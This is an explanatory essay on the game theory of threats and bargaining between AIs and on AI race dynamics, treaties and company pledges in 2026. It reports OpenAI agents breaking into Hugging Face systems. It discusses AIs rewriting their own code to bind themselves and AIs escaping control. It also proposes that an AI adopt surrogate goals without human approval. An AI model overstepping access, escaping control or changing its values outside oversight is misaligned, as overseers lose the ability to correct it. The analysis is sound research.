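Suppose the threatener commits with probability 0.3 and the target with probability 0.4, neither knowing what the other has done. Nothing happens in 70 percent of cases, the target concedes in 18 percent, and the threatener carries out the threat in 12 percent. On average the threatener gains 0.24 and the target loses 1.56. More than three quarters of the target's loss comes from threats that are carried out, although concessions are more common.

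The table leaves out the outsiders whom the threat would harm. If the target's loss of 10 represents 1,000 units of their suffering at a concern weight of 0.01, their expected suffering is 120 units. Neither player wants them to suffer, but if the threatener doesn't care about them, only its own loss of 1 deters it.

Each side wants to commit first, but for different reasons. If the target refuses with probability f, a committed threatener gets 2(1 − f) − f = 2 − 3f on average, so it gains from committing if f is below 2/3. A target that commits to refusing after the threatener has committed loses 10 instead of 2. Its commitment helps only if the threatener learns of it or expects it before deciding whether to commit.

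### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls the contest to commit first a commitment race. It arises among agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore history, including whether their opponent created the situation on purpose. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever they expect to get away with it and give in to any credible threat unless this would damage their reputation too much. In Chicken, such a driver wins by visibly throwing out the steering wheel before the other driver does.

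An agent goes first in a commitment race if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. Two agents can therefore both go first, with disastrous results. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

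Even well-intentioned commitments can lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve, after briefly thinking about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. The first considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they must divide 10 units of a resource, and the first AI can use only 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 3.3 and the second about 6.7. If each insists on the share its own standard gives it, each considers the other a bully and they go to war.

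Kokotajlo argues that even an AI clever enough to be dangerous could fall into a commitment race. Agents in the race gain an advantage by committing before they have thought carefully, so they may not be very wise when they commit. They would all benefit if everyone waited to learn more, but each benefits from committing before the others.

Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats, so AIs may not either. Kokotajlo responds that people are bad at binding themselves, citing a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI might bind itself simply by changing its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against, and need a good reputation less if it expects to meet few other powerful agents. These are good reasons not to extrapolate from peaceful societies, but the argument depends heavily on technology, because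 a commitment that an AI can easily reverse, or that nobody else can verify, gives it little advantage in a race. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a major problem.

Transparency can make commitment races better or worse. In a game of Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it, so secrecy removes one reason to commit. But close monitoring may reveal a doomsday device before its builders finish it. If every commitment became visible as soon as it was made, two agents could never both commit without knowing what the other had done. The slower one would give way, so threats would succeed more often, but threateners would seldom have to carry them out.

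Verifying a commitment after a delay can be worse than verifying it instantly or not at all. Suppose two agents each plan to commit at a random moment in the next ten days, unless they learn that the other already has. If verification takes a day, there is a 19 percent chance that both commit before learning of the other's commitment. If it takes an hour, the chance is less than 1 percent. One proposed protocol adds a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, during which agents can withdraw it. This gives them time to notice a clash, although each may hold out in the hope that the other will withdraw.

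### Refusing every threat

The simplest defense is to refuse all threats and make sure everyone knows it. In the threat game, a threatener that is certain the target will refuse gets −1 by committing and 0 by doing nothing, so it leaves the target alone. Some researchers expect sufficiently rational agents to adopt such a policy and therefore doubt that threats between them will be a problem.

However, partial adoption of a policy of refusing threats can increase how often threats are carried out. Suppose 30 percent of potential threateners can commit to carrying out a threat, and do so whenever they expect to gain. If targets refuse 40 percent of the time, threateners carry out threats in 12 percent of cases, as before. If targets refuse 60 percent of the time, the figure rises to 18 percent, because threateners still expect to gain on average. If targets refuse 70 percent of the time, threateners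 no longer expect to gain, so they stop making threats and the figure falls to zero.

That last result requires the threateners to know the refusal rate before they commit. If they committed while still expecting easier targets, a 70 percent refusal rate would lead them to carry out threats in 21 percent of cases. Threatening someone who always refuses may be irrational, but a threatener who doesn't know the target's policy can rationally expect the target to give in and be wrong. An AI that adopts a policy of refusal late, or can't prove that it has one, still faces this risk.

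A target also doesn't have to refuse every threat. With these payoffs, it can concede slightly less than a third of the time and threats will still be unprofitable on average. Conceding sometimes also spares the target some of the damage if a threatener has miscalculated. But this works only if the target knows roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Both this policy and always refusing also require a way to distinguish a threat from a hard but legitimate bargain, and the two AIs with different ideas of bullying went wrong at this step.

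### Conditional commitments and disclosure

AIs may be able to make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two states, each got 2 if both waited to deploy and 1 if both deployed. Suppose each state hands the decision to a program that can read the other's code, with the instruction to wait only if the other program has the same instruction. Both states then wait and get 2. A state that omits the instruction gets at most 1, because the other state's program deploys. Waiting is therefore an equilibrium for both states, even though a promise to wait was worthless in the original game. Researchers call this approach open-source game theory.

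Conditional commitment is more plausible for AIs than for governments, because nobody can inspect a government's intentions line by line. DiGiovanni suggests that AIs might commit themselves by delegating to subagents with instructions that others can audit. But agents can use the same ability to make threats more credible, and conditional commitments don't settle what counts as a fair demand. Suppose two AIs have each committed to demanding 60 percent of a resource. Each could promise to back down if it found the other's demand incompatible, but if the other knew this, it would have a reason to demand a lot and never back down. Both may therefore prefer to keep their unconditional commitments.

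Conditional disclosure applies the same idea to private information. The state with the secret weapon didn't want to reveal it because its rival might prepare a defense. It could agree to reveal the weapon only to a rival already bound to use the information solely for a settlement. If A's real chance of winning is 0.9, war is worth 7 to A and −1 to B. Once both know this, they might agree to give A 9 and B 1, which leaves each 2 better off than war. DiGiovanni cites a 2022 paper with Jesse Clifton on such disclosure, as part of research on ways to make cooperation rational.

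The remedy depends on whether the information can be verified. An AI might prove what its code contains, or demonstrate a weapon to a program that deletes the details after calculating a settlement. It is harder to prove how much pain an opponent would endure before giving in, especially if even the opponent doesn't know.

### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals, unlike these methods, are designed to reduce the harm done when a threatener carries out a threat. An agent adopts a harmless extra goal, such as preventing anyone from pressing a certain button, so that a threatener can threaten to press the button instead of threatening to harm someone. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the name in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

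Suppose the target in the threat game minds the button as much as it minded the original harm, and is exactly as likely to concede. Suppose also that pressing the button costs the threatener 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would cost to carry out the original threat. With the same probabilities of commitment as before, the payoffs become:

| | Original threat | Threat to press the button |
|---|---|---|
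| Target concedes (18%) | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| Threatener isn't committed (70%) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatener carries out the threat (12%) | −1, −10 | −0.9, 0 |
| Average | 0.24, −1.56 | 0.252, −0.36 |

The table gives the target's payoffs according to its original values, under which a pressed button is no loss. The target's average loss falls by more than three quarters, and the threatener also gains slightly. The outsiders gain most, since their expected suffering falls from 120 units to zero.

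The surrogate goal works only if the target treats the two kinds of threat alike, a property that DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence. If either threat has a 60 percent chance of winning a concession, a committed threatener expects a payoff of 0.8 from the original threat and 0.84 from threatening the button. If the target concedes to fewer than about 58.6 percent of threats against the button, the threatener does better by returning to the original threat. The target must therefore give up things it really values to protect a button it has no deeper reason to care about, and an AI that recognizes this would be tempted to stop conceding.

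The threatener must also believe that the target has the goal. The target could be bluffing, so the threatener needs some way to verify the goal, such as inspecting the AI's code or training. DiGiovanni suggests making up for any remaining doubt by choosing a surrogate threat that would hurt the threatener much less to carry out. If pressing the button lowers the threatener's payoff by only 0.5, the threatener prefers this threat as long as the chance of concession is above 52 percent. However, reducing the threatener's loss also makes threats worthwhile against more stubborn targets. Threatening the original harm is worthwhile only if the target refuses less than two thirds of the time, but with the button this limit rises to 80 percent.

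DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has a surrogate goal has something to lose when it decides how stubborn to be. If its makers decide this first, knowing that threats will target only a surrogate goal they don't care about, they may make the AI far too stubborn. The threatener would notice and target the original goal instead.

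Even a perfect surrogate goal leaves concessions as common as before, and a concession may itself cause suffering, for instance if the threatener demands more resources for a cruel project. Surrogate goals address threats made for profit, but they do little against a threatener that wants suffering for its own sake, out of sadism or hatred, because a harmless substitute, such as pressing a button, wouldn't satisfy it.

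### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later generalized the idea under the name safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the agents would otherwise have bargained. More formally, let p be the programs that decide how the agents act, and let f(p) be the programs after the change. The change f is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in some set of possible programs, f(p) gives each agent at least as high a payoff as p does. The agents can therefore adopt f without predicting how the negotiation will go or agreeing on what is fair. The AIs that punished bullying failed because they disagreed about what was fair.

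DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50 percent share for its own values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Both could add a clause to their programs saying that if the other program has a similar clause and the negotiation fails, they will fight for control without doomsday devices. Neither changes its demand, so neither gives up any bargaining power, but a failed negotiation no longer sets off a doomsday device. Loose historical precedents include single combat between champions in place of a battle, and counting coup, in which warriors of the North American Plains won honor by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

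Agents may have reasons not to adopt an improvement even if it would benefit everyone. The main worry is that an agent may demand more if conflict will be less harmful, just as insured drivers may take more risks. Its opponent may refuse to adopt the improvement for that reason. Agents might also each insist on the improvement that favors them, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

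In 2024, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found conditions under which agents individually prefer to use the same safe Pareto improvement, which leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. Suppose one AI demands 80 percent and the other demands 50 percent. Instead of a doomsday device, the first AI is guaranteed an outcome at least as good as keeping 50 percent, and the second is guaranteed one at least as good as keeping 20 percent. The first AI can't improve its guarantee by demanding 90 percent, because its guarantee depends on what the other AI demands.

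The result requires demanding assumptions. It assumes that the agents commit independently, although in reality one might broadcast its commitment first to influence the other. It also assumes that each agent can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, not just what it does in the actual negotiation. Finally, agents must not expect an opponent that rejects the improvement to bargain harder against those who accept it. DiGiovanni argues that bargaining harder would be self-defeating if it disqualified the opponent from the guarantee, but concedes that agents might react to crude signals, such as whether someone uses these methods at all. One of the paper's algorithms also offers the guarantee unconditionally, which invites exploitation. DiGiovanni thinks this is probably easy to fix but has not confirmed it.

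Researchers also disagree about how strictly an agent must avoid raising its demands. Suppose an AI demands 60 percent whether or not its opponent joins the scheme, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known in advance that the opponent wouldn't join. The opponent loses nothing by joining, since it faces the same demand either way. But the AI demands more because the conflict might be safer, and if the opponent stays out, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. Some researchers would therefore require the AI to keep its demand at 50. This standard seems better for anyone worried about the victims of a war, because it prevents the scheme from backfiring when only one side uses it.

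Oesterheld has pointed out a further gap in the argument. Even if everyone does better with surrogate goals than with their default strategies, they might still choose some other option. For example, the target in the threat game might prefer to become known for never conceding, which would save it the remaining 0.36 if it succeeded. The 2024 result is meant to close this gap by covering any programs the agents might have used.

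Promises may be easier to verify if agents only need to check them after the fact. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements that rely on such commitments. They found efficient algorithms for deciding whether an improvement exists in some cases, and showed that other cases are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. AIs in a complicated conflict might therefore fail to find a safe Pareto improvement in time, even if one exists.

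These guarantees cover only the agents that bargain. A simulated war detailed enough to settle a dispute might contain soldiers and civilians who really suffer. The simulation would still count as a safe Pareto improvement if neither side cared about them, and if simulated wars were easy to run, there might be many. Likewise, a surrogate goal protects outsiders only if carrying out the new threat harms no one, and two players who are indifferent to outsiders have no reason to insist on that. Advocates for outsiders would need to get this requirement into the design.

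### How likely such threats are

Estimates of how often powerful agents would make and carry out such threats rest mostly on judgment. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers several kinds of deliberately caused suffering among the largest suffering risks in expectation, but acknowledges that some very smart people doubt that catastrophic conflict between AIs is likely. Its staff chose to work on the subject because they find it important, so their agreement with each other is weak evidence that these risks are large.

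*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) raises a related concern while asking how the future could go very well if only some people aim at what is morally best. Those people might trade with others who want different things, but threats could cancel or outweigh the gains from such trade. Even rare threats might be enough. If a unit of resources used to carry out threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good, spending 1 percent of resources on threats slightly more than cancels the good done by the other 99 percent. People who give suffering more weight than happiness would use a higher ratio, so for them an even smaller share would be enough.

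Experiments suggest that AI agents can fail to coordinate even when they are not designed to make threats. Stastny and colleagues (2021) used a learning algorithm called LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its behavior affects what the other learns. They compared pairs that had trained together with pairs from separate training runs, which imitates AIs from different companies meeting for the first time. Agents from separate runs still cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But in a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, they often reached outcomes that were worse for both than an available alternative.

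The likely reason is that the Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, whereas Bach or Stravinsky has several. If half the training runs settle on Bach and half on Stravinsky, two agents from separate runs will have incompatible habits about half the time. Stastny and colleagues partly solved the problem by training agents to follow several standards of fairness and then negotiate over which to use. The experiment supports the claim that separately trained AIs can clash without malice, but its agents were simple learners, very different from today's language models, and could not cause serious harm.

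*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) proposes testing whether current models recommend irreversible bargaining commitments without considering safer alternatives, or misunderstand how safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) work. The tests would start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents in simulated diplomacy. DiGiovanni and colleagues have found informally that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these methods, even with substantial background material. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and is unsure how much the results will reveal about future systems.

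DiGiovanni nevertheless expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. Working on them now could still be useful because people might accidentally prevent this. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal to limit the damage. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks it would add little risk of misalignment. Developers may be harder to convince, since the AI would have to judge when the exception applied. Few people are working on such questions. In a call for recruits, the Center on Long-Term Risk estimated that the total effort on safe Pareto improvements was equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff.

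## Treaties, pledges and self-enforcing pacts

Two AIs might keep an agreement because each can read the other's code. Governments and companies can't inspect each other that way, and no world authority can force a great power to honor a treaty. An agreement between them lasts only if each side expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Whether both sides expect that depends partly on which game they are playing.

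### Which game the race is

Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one. The country that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which stands for catastrophes such as losing control of the AGI.

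Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. Against a cautious rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. This is worth 1.6 (0.2 × 8), but it also brings on the cost c. Against a rival that accelerates, accelerating is again worth 1.6, and it adds no cost because the rival has already created the danger. If c is 1, accelerating is therefore better whatever the rival does, and the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is 2, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, which makes it a Stag Hunt. In general, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

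(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

So despite its title, the RAND report doesn't claim that the race must be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

*The Manhattan Trap* starts from the usual argument for racing, which is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might go to war to stop the project, and a state that lost control of its own system would face something stronger than its army. Even if it kept control, the few people running the system could overthrow the government. The paper concludes that states would rather all hold back. In its illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1 in 9. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to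 1 in 2. The conclusion that restraint is easy therefore depends heavily on the value of 10, which nobody has measured.

The paper also describes a case in which a state that cares only about survival would build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own system would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. A treaty that cut the chance of a Chinese system to 5 percent would reverse the decision without punishing anyone.

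*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from 2026, uses a simpler model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If somebody does, the winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount, unless the winner's AI escapes control, which has probability p and costs both sides D. A side that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD. This is less than 0, so that building alone is worse than mutual restraint, when

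p > W/(W + D).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the dividing line is a 10 percent chance of disaster. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more.

The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in this formula, so, as the essay points out, fear of losing can't turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But it does raise how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. Suppose p is 20 percent and D is nine times W. A side should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 44 percent. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 62 percent.

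A commenter on the essay objects that an individual leader may see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, which would make W very large. The author doubts that government leaders think this way, but accepts that the heads of AI companies might.

A treaty needs different terms in the two games. In the RAND example with c = 1, a country that breaks the treaty while its rival keeps it gains 0.6, so the treaty must impose an expected penalty of more than 0.6. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the actual penalty must be more than 1.2. With c = 2, a country that breaks the treaty loses 0.4 even without a penalty, so the treaty only has to give each side confidence that the other will comply.

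The two sides may also disagree about which game they are in. If the dividing line is at 10 percent and one government puts the risk at 5 percent while the other puts it at 30, the first would break a treaty that the second would keep. The second, knowing this, wouldn't sign. Abraham and colleagues likewise think that cooperation depends on a shared assessment of the risk. Evidence that convinces the less worried government that the risk is higher could therefore help a treaty as much as penalties would.

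All three analyses include only harm that matters to the racers. If accelerating harms only outsiders, c is the part of that harm that the countries count as their own. In the RAND example, c must exceed 1.6 before the race becomes a Stag Hunt. A treaty to protect digital minds is therefore likely to need penalties even if a treaty against extinction doesn't.

### How repeated play can replace an enforcer

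An agreement can survive a Prisoner's Dilemma without an outside enforcer if the parties expect to interact repeatedly. Suppose that in each round a state gets T = 5 if it alone cheats, R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both cheat. Suppose also that each state plays a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other cheats and then cheating forever. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a state values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now.

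Cooperating forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth T, followed by P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In a repeated game between two rivals, each side gets 3 per round if both keep a pact and 1 if both break it. A side that cheats while the other complies gets 5 that round, but both sides then stop cooperating for good. The pact can sustain itself only if δ, the weight each side gives to the next round's payoff relative to the current one, is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 over all rounds and cheating 6.5, so neither side gains by cheating. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so each side is better off cheating.

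This result requires that neither side know which round will be the last. If they knew, both would cheat in that round because neither could be punished later. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The possibility that one side will soon win the race for good weakens the agreement in a similar way. If the race ends after each round with probability h, and neither side can gain anything more afterwards, the effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − h). States with δ = 0.9 can then keep the agreement only if h is at most about 44 percent. The limit is lower if the winner gets a lasting prize and cheating improves a state's chance of winning it.

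Abraham and colleagues include both the prize and the shared danger in a repeated version of their model. AGI arrives in each round with a fixed chance, again called h here, and the game then ends. If we leave out what the countries earn before AGI arrives, their condition for a grim trigger to sustain restraint simplifies to

c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B).

A country that cheats gets a head start only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. But cheating sets off a race, which makes AGI dangerous whenever it arrives. With the earlier numbers and c = 1, restraint is impossible in a single round but lasts in the repeated game if h is below 62.5 percent. If c is only 0.1, h must be below 6.25 percent. Earnings before AGI arrives make restraint easier if the countries earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate.

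A round in this model is the time a rival takes to notice cheating and respond, so faster detection lowers h. As AGI gets closer, h rises, and an agreement that was stable for years might collapse in the final months. This supports part of an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects any arms control around superintelligence to be very unstable because either side could break out and win. But if c is greater than the value of a head start (1.6 in this example), restraint can last however close AGI is. The model assumes that accelerating doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. If it does, cheating shortens the time in which the rival can respond.

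Grim triggers can be bad for outsiders, since the punishment for cheating is a race that never stops. If the race is over digital labor, the workers might bear most of that punishment. A shorter punishment may be enough to deter cheating. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a state gains 2 by cheating in the first round, and each later round of mutual cheating lowers its payoff by 2. Discounted at δ = 0.9, one round of punishment takes away 1.8, which is slightly too little, but two rounds take away about 3.4. A sanction that doesn't involve racing, such as cutting off the cheater's supply of computer chips, would be even better for outsiders.

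### Trading knowledge for restraint

A state that is behind in a race may want compensation for giving up its chance to catch up. Stafford and Trager studied a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers share civilian nuclear technology and other states agree not to seek nuclear weapons. Their model has a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of AI knowledge. In every round, each can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any new discovery by the leader might be transformative AI, which ends the race.

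Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds knowledge or the laggard starts doing research, both go back to racing. The leader benefits because it is certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to develop it. Both face fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

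Paying the laggard to stop racing may not work. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in installments, its lead keeps growing, and once the laggard can no longer catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race.

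Stafford and Trager found that when winning matters a great deal, the pact works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of their numerical examples, it holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. The example is from a preliminary draft, and the exact number depends on the model's settings.

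The limits on the gap also depend on how much ordinary AI advances are worth. If they are worth little, a state far enough behind stays out of the race even without a deal. If they are worth too much, the two states race regardless of the gap. Between these extremes, higher stakes can make a deal easier, because a leader with more to lose is willing to bargain with a laggard that is further behind.

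The nuclear precedent is encouraging but hard to interpret. Only 9 of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons, but they also credit alliances that put countries under another state's nuclear protection. Critics worry that the assistance helped spread weapons technology. This problem might be worse for AI, since much of the knowledge that improves ordinary systems could also help a laggard build a transformative one.

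The pact could help or harm beings who aren't party to it. It gives the leader more time for precautions, but it also gives the laggard working designs earlier than it might have found them. If those designs include cheap digital workers that suffer, the pact spreads them to a second country. If the leader has found a way to build workers that don't suffer, it would lose little by sharing the method, and the laggard might use it simply because copying a finished design is cheaper than developing one.

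### Compromise between people with different values

People who want different things may find it easier to make a deal than two states that both want to be first, because the states' aims are directly opposed. In an essay on gains from trade, Tomasik argues that groups with different values can often do better by compromising than by fighting for control. Someone who wants to prevent suffering and someone who wants to settle other planets can both get most of what they want if settlement goes ahead with safeguards that take few resources.

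Suppose a growth faction wants a large AI economy and another faction cares only about preventing suffering. The growth faction has a 90 percent chance of winning control of the country's AI program, and the other has a 10 percent chance. If the growth faction wins, it gets a payoff of 100 and causes 50 units of suffering. If the other faction wins, it closes most of the program, so the growth faction gets 20 and nobody suffers. On average, the growth faction gets 92 and there are 45 units of suffering.

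Now suppose that safeguards would prevent nine tenths of the suffering but lower the growth faction's payoff by 2. The other faction offers to give up its claim to control if the growth faction adopts them. The growth faction then gets 98 for certain, and suffering falls to 5 units, so both factions prefer the deal to a contest, even though the growth faction doesn't care about suffering.

The more the safeguards cost, the more power the other faction needs to get the growth faction to accept them. If they cost 2, the other faction needs more than a 2.5 percent chance of control, because below that the growth faction would rather risk losing control than accept the safeguards. If they cost 30, it needs more than 37.5 percent. A faction with less power could still offer money, technical help or votes, as the Dissenters did in Britain's campaign against the slave trade. Research that makes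 safeguards cheaper would therefore help those who care about suffering even if it persuaded nobody to share their values.

The deal is harder to keep than to make, because once the second faction has given up its claim, the growth faction could save 2 by dropping the safeguards. A laggard that accepts installments from a leader faces the same problem, and in both cases keeping some power to retaliate may help. The second faction could insist on a lasting veto over changes to the safeguards, or have the safeguards built into the system before it gives up its claim.

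Offering to pay developers to reduce suffering could also encourage them to plan crueler systems than they want in order to raise the price, which would turn the trade into extortion. Buyers could offer to pay only for improvements on what a developer would have done anyway, but they would have to guess what that was. A general safeguard written into law or a treaty avoids some of this problem because no developer can raise its own price.

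States could make the same kind of trade with each other. A government that cares about digital minds might accept a smaller share of AI profits in return for a treaty clause that protects those minds.

### What arms control has restrained

History gives reason to doubt that states will sign away a technology they really want. Tomasik quotes the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to make while the agreement was in force. Greenwood found that agreements might have restrained Soviet technology in only one area, the number of separately targeted warheads on existing missiles, which SALT II, signed in 1979, limited. In 1990 he wrote that the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, was arguably more significant. But it too ended only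 a particular use of known technology and didn't stop new technology from developing.

Greenwood's test might miss some successes because it counts only technologies that the United States wanted at the time of the agreement. In a Stag Hunt, a state wants a weapon mainly because it expects its rival to have one, and may stop wanting it once an agreement makes that unlikely. Such an agreement would have restrained nothing by Greenwood's test. His evidence is therefore strongest against treaties that require a state to give up something it would want whatever its rival did.

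Tomasik lists bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as counterexamples. The 1972 biological weapons ban was only a partial success, because the Soviet Union secretly ran a large bioweapons program after joining it. Skeptics say that banning chemical weapons achieves little when conventional forces can kill just as many people. Tomasik replies that such bans matter as precedents for agreements on other weapons.

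Governments banned blinding lasers because of the kind of injury the lasers cause, even though they would have killed far fewer people than bombs do. So states sometimes accept limits on cruelty when the limits barely weaken them militarily. But such bans also protect the signatories' own soldiers and citizens, which a ban on cruelty toward digital minds would not do.

### Pledges and pauses by companies in 2026

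In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the models in which close races erode safety, but a close race is also when a pause may be most needed. Anthropic could instead have promised to pause if its competitors did, which would have protected it from falling behind and given them a reason to join.

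Companies did pause some work later that year. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also abandoned a planned October release.

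The pauses would not have happened if accelerating were always a company's best choice. They suggest that some dangers threaten the companies themselves enough to make a short delay worthwhile. They are weak evidence that a company would stop for months while its rivals continued, because most were brief or covered only part of the company's work. They also followed incidents that could bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, whereas mistreated digital workers could not sue or take their business elsewhere.

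Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating globally. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the call for a slowdown. ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the outside evaluators on its own and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

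Matching promises are a simple form of conditional cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* cites public statements as an example of a relatively weak commitment device, because a party that breaks its word loses mainly credibility. The two companies also matched each other only on evaluators, and gave up much less by doing so than they would by slowing down. A single holdout can defeat a promise to slow down only if everyone else does, and ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

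### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is not legally binding, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

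The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Dates make it easier to tell whether a company has broken its word, but the accord has no legal force and relies on publicity and the government's goodwill to punish violations. The companies can keep all of these promises and still race, because none of the reported terms limits how fast they develop AI or how powerful their systems may become.

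The United States and China also began a formal dialogue. In September, they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before a November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

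In a Stag Hunt, an exchange of this kind could build the confidence each side needs to hold back. It could also stop an accident from looking like an attack. But neither country has promised to hold back, so there is no restraint yet for the other to trust. Their leaders also disagree about whether to have rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the Shenzhen meeting to oppose global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

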